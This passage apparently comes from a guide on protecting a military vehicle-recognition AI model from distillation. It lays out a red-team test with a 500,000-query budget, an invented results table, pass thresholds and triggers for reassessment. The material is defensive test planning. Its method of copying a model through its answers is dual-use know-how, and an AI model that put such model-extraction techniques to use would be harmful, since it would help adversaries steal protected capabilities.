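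Reporting only the total, combined with a fingerprint, looks like the best starting point for a recognition model. Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, which is a hard problem. The method would also show only that the model passed those particular tests. Inspectors can check compliance with some rules without access to the model. For example, if a treaty requires a human to approve each strike, they can examine the control station, its crew's training and the tamper-resistant logs.

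An army preparing for an inspection should write a threat statement that treats the inspector as the adversary. An inspection is one of the few cases where both sides can set the query budget in advance.

### A test plan

Protections that work in a laboratory may fail on the army's own system, so the army has to test them on that system. The threat statement already contains most of the plan, which is the two-team test in which a red team plays the adversary within the fixed budget of 500,000 queries and a second team works without the model's outputs.

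A third team makes this a test of the protections. It has the same budget as the red team, but the developer has switched the protections on. The results might look like this, with all figures invented:

| Team | What it may use | Vehicles identified | Added by the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second team | Free models, public photographs, paid labellers | 60% | – |
| Red team, protections off | The same, plus the public product's answers | 84% | 24 points |
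| Red team, protections on | The same, plus the protected answers | 68% | 8 points |

With the protections on, the copy falls short of both thresholds in the threat statement, which are 80 percent of the vehicles and a 10-point lead over the second team.

The army must write down these thresholds before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept 11 points. Khilar set a good example by recording 184 predictions before running the experiments, publishing all of them, and reporting that 74 had failed. With 2,000 photographs, random variation can shift the difference between two teams by about 2.5 points either way, so 9 points should not count as a clear pass. Cheng and colleagues ran each experiment five times. An army that can't afford five red teams can at least have each team train its final model several times.

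The plan also needs a limit on how much the protections can harm the army's own users. Suppose the army decided to accept a loss of no more than two percentage points, but operators identify 91 percent of vehicles with the unprotected system and 87 percent with the protected one. The protections have failed the test, even though they stopped the adversary from copying the model. The army might then restore the scores on the operators' screens and repeat the test.

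The developer has to take part in the test, since the red team's accounts would otherwise break its terms of service. The staff who watch for distillation shouldn't know when the test will start, so that the army can record how many days and answers pass before they notice. Afterwards the developer should disclose whether it altered any answers, because if the red team received altered answers without knowing it, its results would make the unprotected product look safer than it is.

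The result then goes back into the estimate. One failed attempt might justify lowering the chance that copying succeeds from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance that the outputs save the rival eight months would then fall from about 8 percent to about 4 percent, back under the minister's limit.

That result holds only for the system and the alternatives that the army tested. It should repeat the assessment when any of these events occurs:

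- The developer changes the base model, or the army retrains its own version.
- Outputs become visible in a new place, for example through an API, an ally's accounts or a higher classification level.
- Someone publishes an open-weight model that does the job noticeably better. This may lower the risk, and the army could then drop protections that burden its own users.
- The enemy captures a device.
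- A supplier reports a campaign aimed at the same ability.
- Intelligence officers learn that the rival has finished, or abandoned, another part of the weapon.
- Six months pass without any of these.

The threat model should name one officer who watches for these events and has the authority to order the new test.
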